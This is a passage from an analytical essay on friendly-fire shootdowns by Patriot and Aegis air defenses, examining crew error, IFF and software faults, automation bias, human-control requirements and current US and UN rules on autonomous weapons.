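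The Navy also created an Office of Warfighting Advantage to make sure that lessons from accidents reach future training. This addresses a gap like the one the PDB-6 evaluator encountered, where nobody had to act on a training problem. The office's success will depend on whether it can compel changes, which Breaking Defense does not report.

Staffing may limit all of these reforms. A senior official told Breaking Defense that the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea, which leaves fewer experienced sailors to teach the others. The official also said that commanders certify units to deploy only if they are "manned, trained and equipped," but this is a weak assurance because the Truman group had gone through the same process.

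The Army introduced lessons on questioning the computer's labels, but Hawley found in 2017 that it had mostly added material to the old curriculum without making courses substantially longer. It had not adopted the new approaches researchers recommended, and crews still left console jobs before they became truly proficient.

These criticisms are nearly ten years old, and the Army may have dealt with some of them since. If it no longer uses automatic mode, as the Congressional Research Service reported in August 2026, operators now have to approve every shot, including those at ballistic missiles, so their skill matters more than it did in 2003.

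Many of today's operators probably also have more combat experience, after the war with Iran. That experience will help them with missiles and drones but may teach them much less about friendly aircraft. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) argues that people develop sound intuitions only if their surroundings are regular enough to learn from and they find out whether they were right. A crew that destroys a real missile gets clear feedback, but when the computer briefly labels a friendly jet as a missile and then corrects itself, the crew may never learn how close it came to a mistake. The Army could save the data from such cases and replay them in training, so that crews practice on real hard cases.

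## How much the crews' errors explain, compared with faulty equipment and earlier decisions

Better training might have led the crew that shot down the Tornado to hold fire, but a working transponder would have saved the jet regardless of the crew's training. Some investigators and researchers therefore emphasize equipment, while others emphasize decisions the Army made years earlier. The services have also faulted the officers in charge. These explanations can be compatible, because a shootdown may happen only when several things go wrong at once.

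### Which changes would have saved the Tornado

A but-for test determines whether an event would still have happened if one thing had been different and everything else the same. The Ministry of Defence summary lists eight factors that contributed to the Tornado's loss, but the RAF board said how the outcome would have changed for only some of them. The table lists firing doctrine and training separately, though the board counted them as one factor.

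| If this had been different | What the board found | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The jet's IFF had sent a Mode 4 reply | A reply would have prevented the missile label and the shot | Prevented |
| The crew had delayed firing | The system would probably have reclassified the jet | Less likely |
| The crew had seen a wider picture of the airspace | They would have been more likely to identify the jet as friendly | Less likely |
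| The battery had loaded the Mode 1 codes | The lack of codes increased the probability of the accident | Less likely |
| The computer had used tighter criteria for anti-radiation missiles | The criteria should have matched the known Iraqi threat | Unclear |
| The rules of engagement had been stricter | The rules were not robust enough to protect a mislabeled friendly aircraft | Unclear |
| Training had covered Iraqi threats and false alarms | The training contributed to the accident | Unclear |
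| Planners had allowed for the batteries' positions | The jet might have taken another route | Unclear |
| Aircrew had received clear instructions for flying without IFF | The instructions were misleading | Unclear |

The board's stronger wording about the IFF doesn't show that the IFF contributed more than the criteria did. The board called the effect of tighter criteria "unclear", so they might still have made a large difference. If they had excluded the Tornado's descent, they could have been as effective as a working transponder. The board couldn't be sure of this without knowing the exact criteria, but it did know how Patriot's software treated a Mode 4 reply.

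Some changes may have helped only in combination, such as a cockpit warning that the IFF had failed and clear instructions on what to do next. Testing each change separately can miss this.

### Why shares of blame don't add up

The Tornado's loss can be reduced to four conditions: the jet sent no IFF reply, its descent met the criteria for a missile, the rules allowed a shot in self-defense, and the crew fired before the label changed. If removing any one of them would have saved the jet, each was necessary, and attributing the whole loss to each gives a total of 400 percent.

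Dividing the blame equally among four conditions would give the crew's decision 25 percent. But someone could reasonably count the broad criteria and the jet's route as two conditions instead of one, which would cut the crew's share to 20 percent even though the facts of the accident were the same.

The test can also assign too little blame. The missing codes and a power failure in the jet could each have prevented a Mode 1 identification. If both problems existed, fixing only one would not have made that identification possible, so under the test neither is to blame for the failed identification.

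It is more useful to ask how much each change would reduce future shootdowns. A rough model is:

expected shootdowns = N × a × b × c

Here N is the number of times friendly aircraft pass through a battery's coverage, a is the share of passes in which the aircraft sends no IFF reply, b is the share of those in which the computer labels the aircraft a missile, and c is the share of these wrong labels on which the crew fires. As an invented example, suppose there are a million passes, the aircraft sends no reply in 2 percent of them, the computer mislabels one in 2,000 of these, and crews fire on a fifth of the wrong labels. That gives 20,000 passes without a reply, ten wrong labels and two shootdowns.

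Halving a, b or c would save one aircraft, so improving the crew saves as many aircraft as an equal proportional improvement in IFF or software. The choice then depends on cost and side effects. More hesitant crews may also let real missiles through, while more reliable transponders don't have this drawback. The model treats the factors as independent, but they may not be, because one problem, such as the battery's missing radio equipment, can worsen several of them at once.

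### The technical explanation

The Defense Science Board gave the most technical account of the 2003 shootdowns. Its task force ranked the poor performance of Mode 4 IFF first among the shortfalls it found, the failure to share and combine radar tracks second, and Patriot's largely automatic operation third. It considered the first two to be problems that extended beyond Patriot.

The task force also noted that Patriot had no assigned air defense role in the campaign. It was there to stop ballistic missiles, and it could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles. The crews therefore had no orders to seek out aircraft, but they shot down two because they could not tell with their equipment that no missile was coming.

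Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* quotes Philip Coyle, a former director of operational testing at the Pentagon, who suggested that nobody had fixed IFF because people considered it less important than expensive, highly visible programs. That may explain why US forces went to war with an identification system that had already done badly in exercises. The Tornado's failure to respond to IFF queries had a different direct cause, probably a fault in the British jet's power supply.

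The best argument for blaming the equipment is that a Mode 4 reply keeps the system from labeling an aircraft a missile, even if the crew is tired, frightened or poorly trained. The Navy's later repairs to Aegis software suggest that equipment also contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown.

But IFF problems do not explain the F/A-18's loss well if Hawley's later account is right that the system was tracking a missile that did not exist. The task force's finding about shared data is more relevant to that case.

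The task force described a "complex chain of events and failures" rather than blaming equipment alone, and it also wanted operators to have more control. Arms Control Wonk simplified this by writing as if the IFF problem alone had led to the incidents.

### The Army Research Laboratory's causal model

The causal model that Hawley and his colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory proposed starts much earlier in Patriot's history, with "undisciplined automation," which means automating tasks without enough thought about how this will affect people's performance. Patriot's designers expected operators to deal with whatever the computer could not handle. They gave little attention to which tasks these were, whether people could do them, how to train people for them, or how reliable the computer and crew would be together.

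According to the model, this got worse because the Army neither fully fixed the system's known classification errors nor prepared crews for them, and because both developers and users had too much faith in technology. This created a culture of trusting Patriot without question. Rote drills reinforced that trust, and the Army often put inexperienced soldiers at the key consoles. The crews' excessive reliance on the computer was the last step before the shootdowns.

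In this model, the crew does make an error, but Hawley warns against blaming operators too much, because designers, trainers and commanders made the decisions that led to the error. He also explains why nobody corrected the problem earlier. In his 2017 paper, he describes military procurement as an "irreversible waterfall." Officials set detailed requirements, developers build the system, and most serious testing takes place just before a deadline, when there is little time or money to redesign anything. Faults found that late often remain in the system, and operators have to cope with them.

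The model explains why accidents of this kind were likely, but not why these particular crews had them. General Vane had asked for this explanation of how the Army's air defense branch had reached a point where such incidents were almost inevitable. Other investigators had already reconstructed the details of the incidents.

Up to 40 American Patriot units took part in the campaign, according to the Defense Science Board. The same culture and training practices presumably shaped most of them, yet only a few were involved in shooting down a friendly aircraft. These cases were distinguished by local conditions such as a silent transponder, radio equipment still in transit, and interference that produced a false missile track. The weaknesses in the model may have raised the risk for every battery, with chance determining which ones had an accident.

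The evidence is also stronger for some steps in the model than for others. Operational tests had revealed the classification errors, and the Army's own inquiry criticized the drills, but nobody appears to have measured how much the culture affected crews' decisions. The model is also hard to refute, because a sequence that begins with careless automation could explain almost any mistake by a Patriot crew.

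### Holding the officers in charge responsible

After the F/A-18's loss, the Army's board of inquiry recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the interceptor. It also criticized the crews' training, and Hawley told the officer who led the board that research supported its conclusions. The two disagreed mainly about whether the tactical director deserved a personal penalty when the Army had prepared him so badly.

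Hawley accused the board of hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know an outcome to see it as more predictable than it was. Investigators who know that the interceptor hit a jet will notice every sign that the missile track was false. They may discount the signs that it was real, which the director had to take seriously because a real missile could have killed people.

The Army could test for this bias by replaying the engagement, mixed in with recordings of real missile attacks, to other tactical directors who don't know how it ended. If most failed to abort, the Army would have reprimanded the director for bad luck or bad training, but if most aborted, the result would support the board's judgment. Nobody appears to have published such a test, and the evidence the board relied on is classified, so outsiders can't tell whether Hawley or the board was right.

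Hawley's explanation is open to the same objection, since he calls the shootdowns "incidents waiting to happen." He did write his warning in 1992, and a warrant officer on the investigating team told him it had predicted everything. But that version was unpublished, and the one he cites is from 2005, after the shootdowns. Hawley also concedes that his field is good at predicting what kinds of errors people will make but very weak at predicting when they will make them or how many they will make.

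Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators found fault throughout the chain of command but blamed the Gettysburg's captain most heavily. That article and The Washington Times quote the investigators as calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent," while TWZ has "responsible" instead of "reasonable." "Reasonable" and "prudent" are the usual terms for judging negligence, which means failing to act as a careful person would have in the same position.

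The consequences for the captain are less clear. Air Force Times reports that the Navy relieved him in January 2025, but The Washington Times writes that he left after a standard two-year tour. It adds that the redacted report doesn't indicate whether the Navy fired him for cause. According to TWZ, a senior officer said the Navy had taken action "across all the operators involved" but that he felt no obligation to publish the results.

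Holding a captain answerable is reasonable even when his equipment is faulty, because he has the authority to fire and can order checks before anyone fires. If he expects to have to explain his decisions, he has more reason to ask before an attack whether the IFF is working. Faulting him for not asking also depends less on hindsight, because the equipment had been failing for weeks.

According to Air Force Times, investigators found that the aircrew were upset because they believed nobody was fixing the problem and there was a lack of accountability. The investigators said this was why accounts of the shootdown had appeared on social media without permission.

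But the strictest version of command responsibility goes too far. In 2017 two Navy destroyers collided with other vessels, and 17 sailors died. Admiral John Richardson, then the head of the Navy, said that nothing had been outside the control of the captains and their crews, according to ProPublica. But investigators found that the crews had too little training, too much work and too little sleep, Breaking Defense reports. A captain can manage some of these problems but can't recruit more sailors. When senior leaders assign all the blame to a ship's captain and crew, they draw attention away from their own decisions. ProPublica reports that Richardson faced accusations of trying to influence the inquiry.

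The Gettysburg's captain didn't control everything that contributed to the shootdown, since the IFF fault affected other ships and his cruiser had no part in planning the air strikes. Punishing only him would leave those problems in place. Heavy punishment could also discourage sailors from reporting faults, and poor reporting was already one of the strike group's problems.

The person who should be held responsible for a shot is not necessarily the one who could most surely have prevented it by acting differently. The Navy might be right to remove the captain even if repairing the IFF would do more to prevent the next shootdown.

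The crew's judgment explains the most in the Gettysburg case, because people chose to fire despite several signs that the jets were friendly. It explains less of the Tornado's loss, where the crew followed their rules and training and had almost no independent information. In the F/A-18 case, the director made a serious error, but it led to a launch only because commanders had adopted a procedure in which readying a launcher could fire it.

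### Were these accidents inevitable?

Hawley considers the Patriot shootdowns "normal accidents," a term he takes from the sociologist Charles Perrow. Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex, so that small failures can combine in ways nobody expected, and tightly coupled, so that each failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. He called such accidents normal because they result from the nature of the system, even if they are rare.

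The F/A-18's loss fits this description. Interference produced a false missile track, an order to prepare launchers had the effect of an order to fire, and the interceptor's seeker happened to find a jet. The standby procedure that made the order dangerous was a safety measure, which shows that safeguards can make a system more complex and create new ways for it to fail.

The Tornado's loss fits Perrow's theory less well. Testers already knew that Patriot misclassified aircraft, and Mode 4 IFF had performed badly in exercises, so someone could have predicted that the computer would eventually classify a jet that didn't answer IFF as a missile. If Hawley's 1992 paper did predict everything that happened, the failures were not the unexpected interactions that Perrow had in mind. Ignoring a known fault is a more ordinary mistake, and organizations can correct it.

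Navy officials repeatedly stressed that the Gettysburg shootdown and the three other accidents of the deployment were preventable, according to The Aviationist. This doesn't necessarily contradict Perrow, because each accident can be preventable while some accident remains very likely. If p is the chance of a wrongful shot each time a friendly aircraft passes a battery, the chance of at least one such shot in n passes is:

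P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With two million passes and a one-in-a-million chance of a shootdown on each, the chance of at least one shootdown is 86 percent. If the chance per pass falls to one in 20 million, the overall chance is about 10 percent. At either rate a shootdown becomes almost certain if forces fly enough missions, but at the lower rate most campaigns of this size would have none. Reducing the frequency of accidents is worthwhile even if they are inevitable in the long run.

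Some organizations seem to keep serious accidents rare under difficult conditions. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe call them high-reliability organizations. Hawley gives air traffic control, nuclear submarines and aircraft carrier decks as examples. People in these organizations stay wary when everything seems normal and try to catch small errors before they grow.

Hawley judged that Patriot units did not meet this standard in 2003 and still did not in 2017. He doesn't compare them with the other organizations point by point, but unquestioning trust in a computer is nearly the opposite of such wariness. He adds that several high-reliability organizations had to develop their own subcultures, which often put them at odds with their parent organizations. Patriot units would find it hard to develop one because the Army keeps moving their soldiers to other jobs.

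Patriot crews also get much less feedback than aircraft carrier deck crews, who launch and recover jets throughout a deployment and see at once whether each attempt worked. American Patriot units carried out only 11 engagements in the 2003 campaign.

Carrier decks still have accidents, however, as the Harry S. Truman's deployment showed. On 28 April 2025, the carrier lost an F/A-18 and a tow tractor from its hangar bay while turning to evade a ballistic missile. On 6 May, it lost another F/A-18 when an arresting wire, which stops landing jets, failed. U.S. Fleet Forces Command attributed the first loss mainly to the aircraft's brakes, made worse by poor communication between the bridge, flight deck and hangar. It blamed the second on a faulty damper, with inadequate maintenance, low staffing and insufficient training among the contributing factors. Breaking Defense reported that sailors had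 also missed visible problems during inspections.

Two losses in a nine-month deployment don't disprove the claim that carrier decks are unusually reliable. Testing that claim would require accident rates per launch and landing, and comparisons with organizations that have the same habits but worse safety records. But the investigators' findings suggest that a carrier can lose its good habits when it lacks people, knowledge or upkeep. Patriot units could presumably learn some of these habits, but they would need stable crews and regular practice to keep them.

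### The missing evidence

Only three shootdowns have been investigated in enough detail to compare, and much of the evidence about them is secret. The Defense Science Board classified its full report. Its list of briefings includes investigations by the Army's inspector general and the Air Force, as well as an additional assessment of the F/A-18 shootdown. Their findings could help explain what the crews knew.

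One official account of the F/A-18's loss may be easier to find, because a reader told the blog Arms Control Wonk that the father of the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, had a web page with a copy of the accident report. The blog doesn't specify which investigation produced the report. If the report reconstructs the radar tracks, it could help settle whether the computer mislabeled the jet or created a false missile.

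The Navy's records have similar gaps. Naval Safety Command, which handles its accident reports, lists no redacted safety investigation reports in its public reading room. The loss of three F-15Es over Kuwait in 2026 can't be counted as another case, because a ground battery may not have been involved. People familiar with the matter told Air & Space Forces Magazine that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was suspected of involvement.

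The most important missing evidence is how often crews saw a wrong label and correctly refused to fire. The table, which counts both 2003 shootdowns as responses to wrong labels and uses invented totals for the number of wrong labels, shows why this matters.

| Wrong labels during the campaign | Times a missile was fired | Wrong labels the crews caught |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 20 | 2 | 90% |
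| 200 | 2 | 99% |

Nobody can put a reliable number on how much the crews' errors contributed, because the public record doesn't show whether the software produced two wrong labels or 200. If there were only two, the crews caught neither, and improving their judgment should be a priority. They caught almost all of them if there were 200, in which case the software was producing far too many errors for people to catch every time.

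The Army might be able to find out how often crews caught Patriot's mistakes in labeling friendly aircraft by comparing any recordings it kept of the system's tracks with the aircraft's flight records. Researchers would have to separate cases in which the crew recognized the mistake and deliberately held fire from those in which the computer corrected its label before anyone could act.

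## Requiring a human decision before firing

The most commonly proposed remedy for all these failures is to require a person to approve the shot before the weapon can fire. In two of the three investigated shootdowns, those of the Tornado and the Super Hornet, a person did decide to fire.

Requiring a person to approve firing can save a friendly aircraft only if that person would sometimes refuse. The delay can also lead to deaths when the target is a real missile.

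### What commanders tried with Patriot

After the Tornado's loss, commanders kept launchers on standby for a second look, which gave people a veto over every launch. But the veto applied to the launcher rather than the target, so an order meant only as preparation could destroy the F/A-18.

Semi-automatic mode would have let the crew check each target before firing. It was probably not used because it was slower. In their 2024 study of automation bias, Kahn and colleagues cite the Defense Science Board's finding that the Army preferred automatic mode because it let the system operate faster. But standby also gave up some of that speed.

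The Air Force went further after the second loss and took the decision to fire away from the batteries. There was a good argument for this when a track might be an aircraft, because Air Force controllers knew far more than a battery about where friendly jets were. They could help less when the track was a ballistic missile, and often had too little time to do so.

Patriot fired no more missiles in that war, so nobody learned whether the controllers would have caught a wrong label. Hawley wrote in 2017 that the Air Force still had authority over every Patriot shot, but under the Army's 2020 field manual, commanders should delegate that authority to the lowest level possible. Practice may have changed in between, or it may vary by theater.

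The Defense Science Board called for a less drastic change, giving operators more control. With finer controls, an operator might hold fire on one doubtful track while the computer engaged the rest, or tell the computer to treat everything in a return corridor as friendly. Without them, an operator may have to choose between protecting a jet and protecting the people below from missiles.

### "A warm body" at the console

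By 2017 Patriot and similar systems had operated for about 20 years under a legal mandate for "positive human control." According to Hawley, nobody ever clearly defined the term, and the mandate had little effect on how the Army developed or used the systems. Officials considered the requirement met even if there was little more than "a warm body at the system's control station."

Hawley concludes that an automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in effect fully automated. If the computer recommends 100 shots, five of them at friendly aircraft, and the crew approves all 100, the system fires the same missiles as it would in automatic mode, only a few seconds later. To find out whether a crew is in control, the Army would have to measure how often the crew refuses a recommendation and how often those refusals are right.

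Taken literally, the claim is too strong, because the mode still matters. In semi-automatic mode, even a badly trained crew would not have hit the F/A-18 just by readying a launcher. They might still have ordered the shot, since they believed a missile was coming, but the director's misunderstanding alone would not have caused a launch.

Hawley argues more broadly that systems like Patriot occupy a "dangerous middle ground," where the computer isn't reliable enough to work without people and people are poor at stepping in when it fails. Making someone responsible for supervision, and reminding them of it, does not ensure that they supervise. In cars, Tesla's Autopilot also requires the driver to supervise, but Kahn and colleagues describe how US road-safety regulators linked at least 13 fatal crashes to its foreseeable misuse. In 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars to add alerts and checks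 on the driver, and within months the regulators opened another investigation into Autosteer and the update.

### Has human control lost its meaning?

Diplomats and campaigners often demand "meaningful human control" over weapons. Definitions vary, but they usually require a decision by a trained person who has adequate information about the target and the weapon, and time to intervene. The system should also be predictable and well tested.

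Bode (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, argues that air defense has been weakening this standard for decades. She and Tom Watts cataloged 28 air defense systems and studied some of their best-known failures. They concluded that developing, testing and using these systems had gradually reduced human control in specific situations and set bad precedents for what counts as meaningful control. Those precedents could spread widely, because 89 states operate air defense systems, according to an estimate cited by Drone Wars UK (2021).

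The Tornado case fits their argument well. The crew consciously decided to fire, but had very little information or time. If that counts as human control, then so does almost any shot fired with an operator present.

A general decline in human control is harder to show from famous failures. When a crew correctly rejects a wrong label, there is no accident to study, so we can't tell from the failures how often human control works. And if the Army has indeed stopped using Patriot's automatic mode, at least one change has been toward more human control.

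In their West Point study, Kahn and colleagues list later work by Bode among warnings that decision aids can turn operators into passive recipients of a machine's output. The cadets' results suggest that this passivity isn't inevitable. Kahn and colleagues also reply that the error is usually human rather than technological, except where standing procedures require uncritical trust.

That exception matters a great deal for Patriot. When an army trains its crews to trust a system without question, their control over it is empty in the way Bode and Watts describe, whether the blame belongs to the software or to the officers who designed the training.

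### Patriot and Aegis compared

If organizations can keep human control meaningful, the Navy should be the place to see it. In a study for CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, Kahn and colleagues compared Army and Navy practice because the two services use similar technology in different ways.

| Function | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks by hand | Sailors assess each track and assign an identity | Operators do the same |
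| Identifying tracks automatically | Sailors can separately switch on IFF challenges within a chosen area, automatic identities, and removal of false tracks | Operators switch on one automatic identification mode |
| Recommending a shot | "Auto SM" | Semi-automatic mode |
| Firing unless someone stops it | "Auto-Special" | Automatic mode |

The Army's and Navy's systems can do nearly the same things, so the study attributes the contrast between the services mainly to staffing, training and doctrine. The Army made automatic engagement the default, while the Navy assigned several qualified sailors to each air engagement and stressed their responsibility for it. Kahn and colleagues call the Army's approach a bias toward the system and the Navy's a bias toward the human.

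The comparison came out in November 2024, a month before the Gettysburg shootdown. The cruiser had both features that distinguish the Navy's approach, a larger team and a human decision to fire, yet its captain still fired at two friendly jets. The study had cited the Vincennes and concluded that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident. But the Gettysburg shootdown makes it harder to present Aegis practice as the safer model, particularly as nobody has published comparable rates of wrong shots for the two systems.

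The comparison better supports the narrower conclusion that the two approaches fail in different ways. The Patriot crew accepted a computer's wrong label for the Tornado. The crews of the Vincennes and the Gettysburg formed their own wrong beliefs and missed data that contradicted them, and requiring human approval does not prevent mistakes that start with the crew.

It might help if the system refused a launch command whenever any source on the network marked the track as friendly, until the captain confirmed the command. Airliner manufacturers have faced a similar choice between hard and soft limits. Airbus uses hard limits, which stop the pilot from flying the aircraft dangerously, while Boeing uses soft limits, which warn the pilot but can be overridden. Kahn and colleagues find that both can be safe if the manufacturer applies them consistently and explains them to pilots. Boeing failed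 to explain new software on the 737 Max well, and two crashes killed 346 people.

A soft limit seems better for a warship because stale or wrongly matched IFF data could mark an enemy missile as friendly. The limit would have helped the Super Hornets only if a friendly marking had reached the cruiser's system before the cruiser fired, and it is unclear from public accounts whether one did.

### When firing costs fewer lives than holding fire

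How sure a crew should be before firing depends on the harm from each kind of mistake. Let p be the chance that the track is hostile, F the number of people who die if the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft, and H the number who die if it lets a real missile through. If every interceptor hits, then:

expected deaths from firing = (1 − p)F

expected deaths from holding fire = pH

Firing costs fewer lives when pH is greater than (1 − p)F, which means:

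p > F/(F + H)

If a jet carries two people and the missile would kill 20, the threshold is 2/22, or about 9 percent. At that point the track is ten times as likely to be friendly as hostile. A crew that always fired there would destroy ten jets for each missile it stopped, with 20 deaths on each side of the account. (The "missile" flag in the earlier false-alarm example, with one real missile per 10,000 tracks, falls almost exactly on this line.)

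| Invented situation | F | H | Fire if the chance of a missile exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The missile threatens one person | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| The missile threatens a small camp | 2 | 20 | 9% |
| The missile threatens a crowded barracks | 2 | 200 | 1% |
| The friendly aircraft would be an airliner | 300 | 20 | 94% |

The threshold therefore varies too much for one standard of certainty to suit every target. An anti-radiation missile aims at a radar, which may have relatively few people near it, yet the self-defense rule gave crews the most freedom to fire at this type of missile. However, H should also include any deaths from later missiles that the battery can't stop without its radar.

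### What a delay costs

A crew can often check before deciding. Suppose a call to headquarters always identifies a friendly aircraft, but in a share d of real attacks the answer comes too late to stop the missile. The expected number of deaths is then pdH, and calling is better than firing immediately if:

d < (1 − p)F/(pH)

With F = 2 and H = 20, the results are:

| Chance that the track is hostile | Calling saves lives if it is too late in fewer than |
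|---|---|
| 10% | 90% of real attacks |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A check is much more useful when the label is doubtful than when it is nearly always right. The "ballistic missile" label was right in nine of ten engagements in 2003. For a check on it to be worthwhile, the Air Force's approval would have had to arrive in time in all but about one attack in 90, which seems unlikely. The "anti-radiation missile" label deserved much less confidence, so a call about the Tornado could have been worthwhile even with a sizable risk of delay. Requiring approval for every target imposed the same delay on targets with either label.

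The calculation leaves out several things. Interceptors sometimes miss. If one destroys a real missile with probability k and a friendly jet with probability j, the threshold becomes:

p > jF/(jF + kH)

The chance of missing doesn't change the threshold if both targets are equally easy to hit, but an unsuspecting jet may be easier. If the chance of hitting is j = 0.9 for the jet and k = 0.5 for the other target, the threshold in the main example rises from 9 to 15 percent.

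Pilots who lose confidence in their own side's air defenses may take longer routes, avoid places where troops need them, or turn back. If the indirect harm from a shootdown equaled eight more deaths, F would be 10 and the threshold 33 percent. The model also leaves out later attacks, the limited supply of interceptors and the value of the aircraft. Most importantly, it assumes p is known, but the 2003 crews had no good way to estimate it.

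Fear of blame can push decisions away from the threshold. Research cited in Kahn and colleagues' West Point study found that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, even when the results are the same. A general who expects more criticism for shooting down a friendly jet than for letting a missile through has a reason to require more approvals than would save the most lives. A crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has the opposite incentive.

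### Deciding before the attack

Approving each shot becomes impractical when many weapons arrive together. Suppose 40 missiles will land within two minutes. At the student estimate of 10 to 60 seconds to check and identify a target, one officer could deal with between two and 12 of them. Approving all 40 would leave three seconds for each, enough to press a button but hardly enough to judge anything, so the officer would have only the nominal control that the rule was supposed to prevent.

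Operators can watch the system too closely even under looser supervision. Hawley warns that those who do so in such an attack can be overwhelmed, because they don't give the system enough freedom.

Alternatively, a commander could decide in advance what the system may shoot at by itself. For example, on warning of a launch, he might allow automatic fire for ten minutes, only over the port, and only at objects falling steeply from above where friendly aircraft fly. Anything else would need individual approval. Before setting these limits, the commander could check the flight schedule and the state of the IFF equipment. Aegis already works partly this way, since its Auto-Special mode fires only at threats that meet preset parameters.

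Such limits could greatly reduce friendly aircraft's exposure to automatic fire. If automatic fire is on for 5 percent of a campaign and covers airspace that 10 percent of friendly flights cross, 0.5 percent of flights are exposed to it, provided that flights and attacks are unrelated. But they may well be related, because commanders also use fighters against incoming drones and missiles, as they did on the night of the Gettysburg shootdown.

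The three cases would have called for different limits on firing. Limiting automatic fire to ballistic missiles would have left the decision to fire on the Tornado with the crew, who fired anyway. The same limit would not have protected the F/A-18, because the computer had reported a ballistic missile. Requiring a second sensor to confirm the launch before automatic fire begins might have protected it. On the Gettysburg, a person decided to fire, so a useful limit would have had to apply to people, such as a zone around the carrier's landing route in which nobody could fire without first calling the carrier.

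Limits by target type work best for ballistic missiles, which move unlike any aircraft, but cruise missiles and drones fly at heights and speeds that friendly aircraft also use. Slow drones give crews more time to decide, since one flying at 50 meters per second takes ten minutes to cover 30 kilometers. An enemy who discovers the limits can plan around them, so commanders would have to change them often and keep every crew up to date.

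### Current rules

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot. The Department of Defense's main document on the subject, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), replaced a 2012 version. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Weapons that fire by themselves under an operator's supervision are exempt from the directive's special senior review if they defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks and do not target people. This exemption covers much of what Patriot and Aegis do in automatic mode.

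The directive also contains guidelines for reducing the risk of failures that lead to unintended engagements. The 2012 version, as the Federation of American Scientists quotes it, defined these as the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target, a description that fits friendly fire. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision added a flowchart for officials and a working group on autonomous weapons, but no major new limits on developing them. Commanders and operators must still use the weapons with appropriate care and follow the rules of engagement, according to *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023).

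In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service (2026) still listed January 2023 as the latest update. On 5 June a presidential memorandum gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue a new version and ordered yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 one remains the best public guide.

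Under the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an operator-supervised one can select and engage targets itself unless someone intervenes. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* warns that people routinely confuse the two. The terms need to be applied carefully to a system like Patriot, because its crew can move it from the first category to the second by changing mode.

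The United States promotes the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues. One provision calls for training personnel to understand a system's capabilities and limits, make judgments suited to the context and reduce the risk of automation bias, a standard the Patriot crews of 2003 would not have met.

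A UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons has gone slightly further. Its provisional text of May 2025, which the same study quotes, would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias." The clause does not prescribe a test, but to detect the bias, a military would have to give its crews wrong recommendations and record how often they followed them.

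The text is not yet law. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that in November 2026, parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave the group two years to develop an instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at once. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, which would probably include automated air defenses.

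About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one can block new measures.
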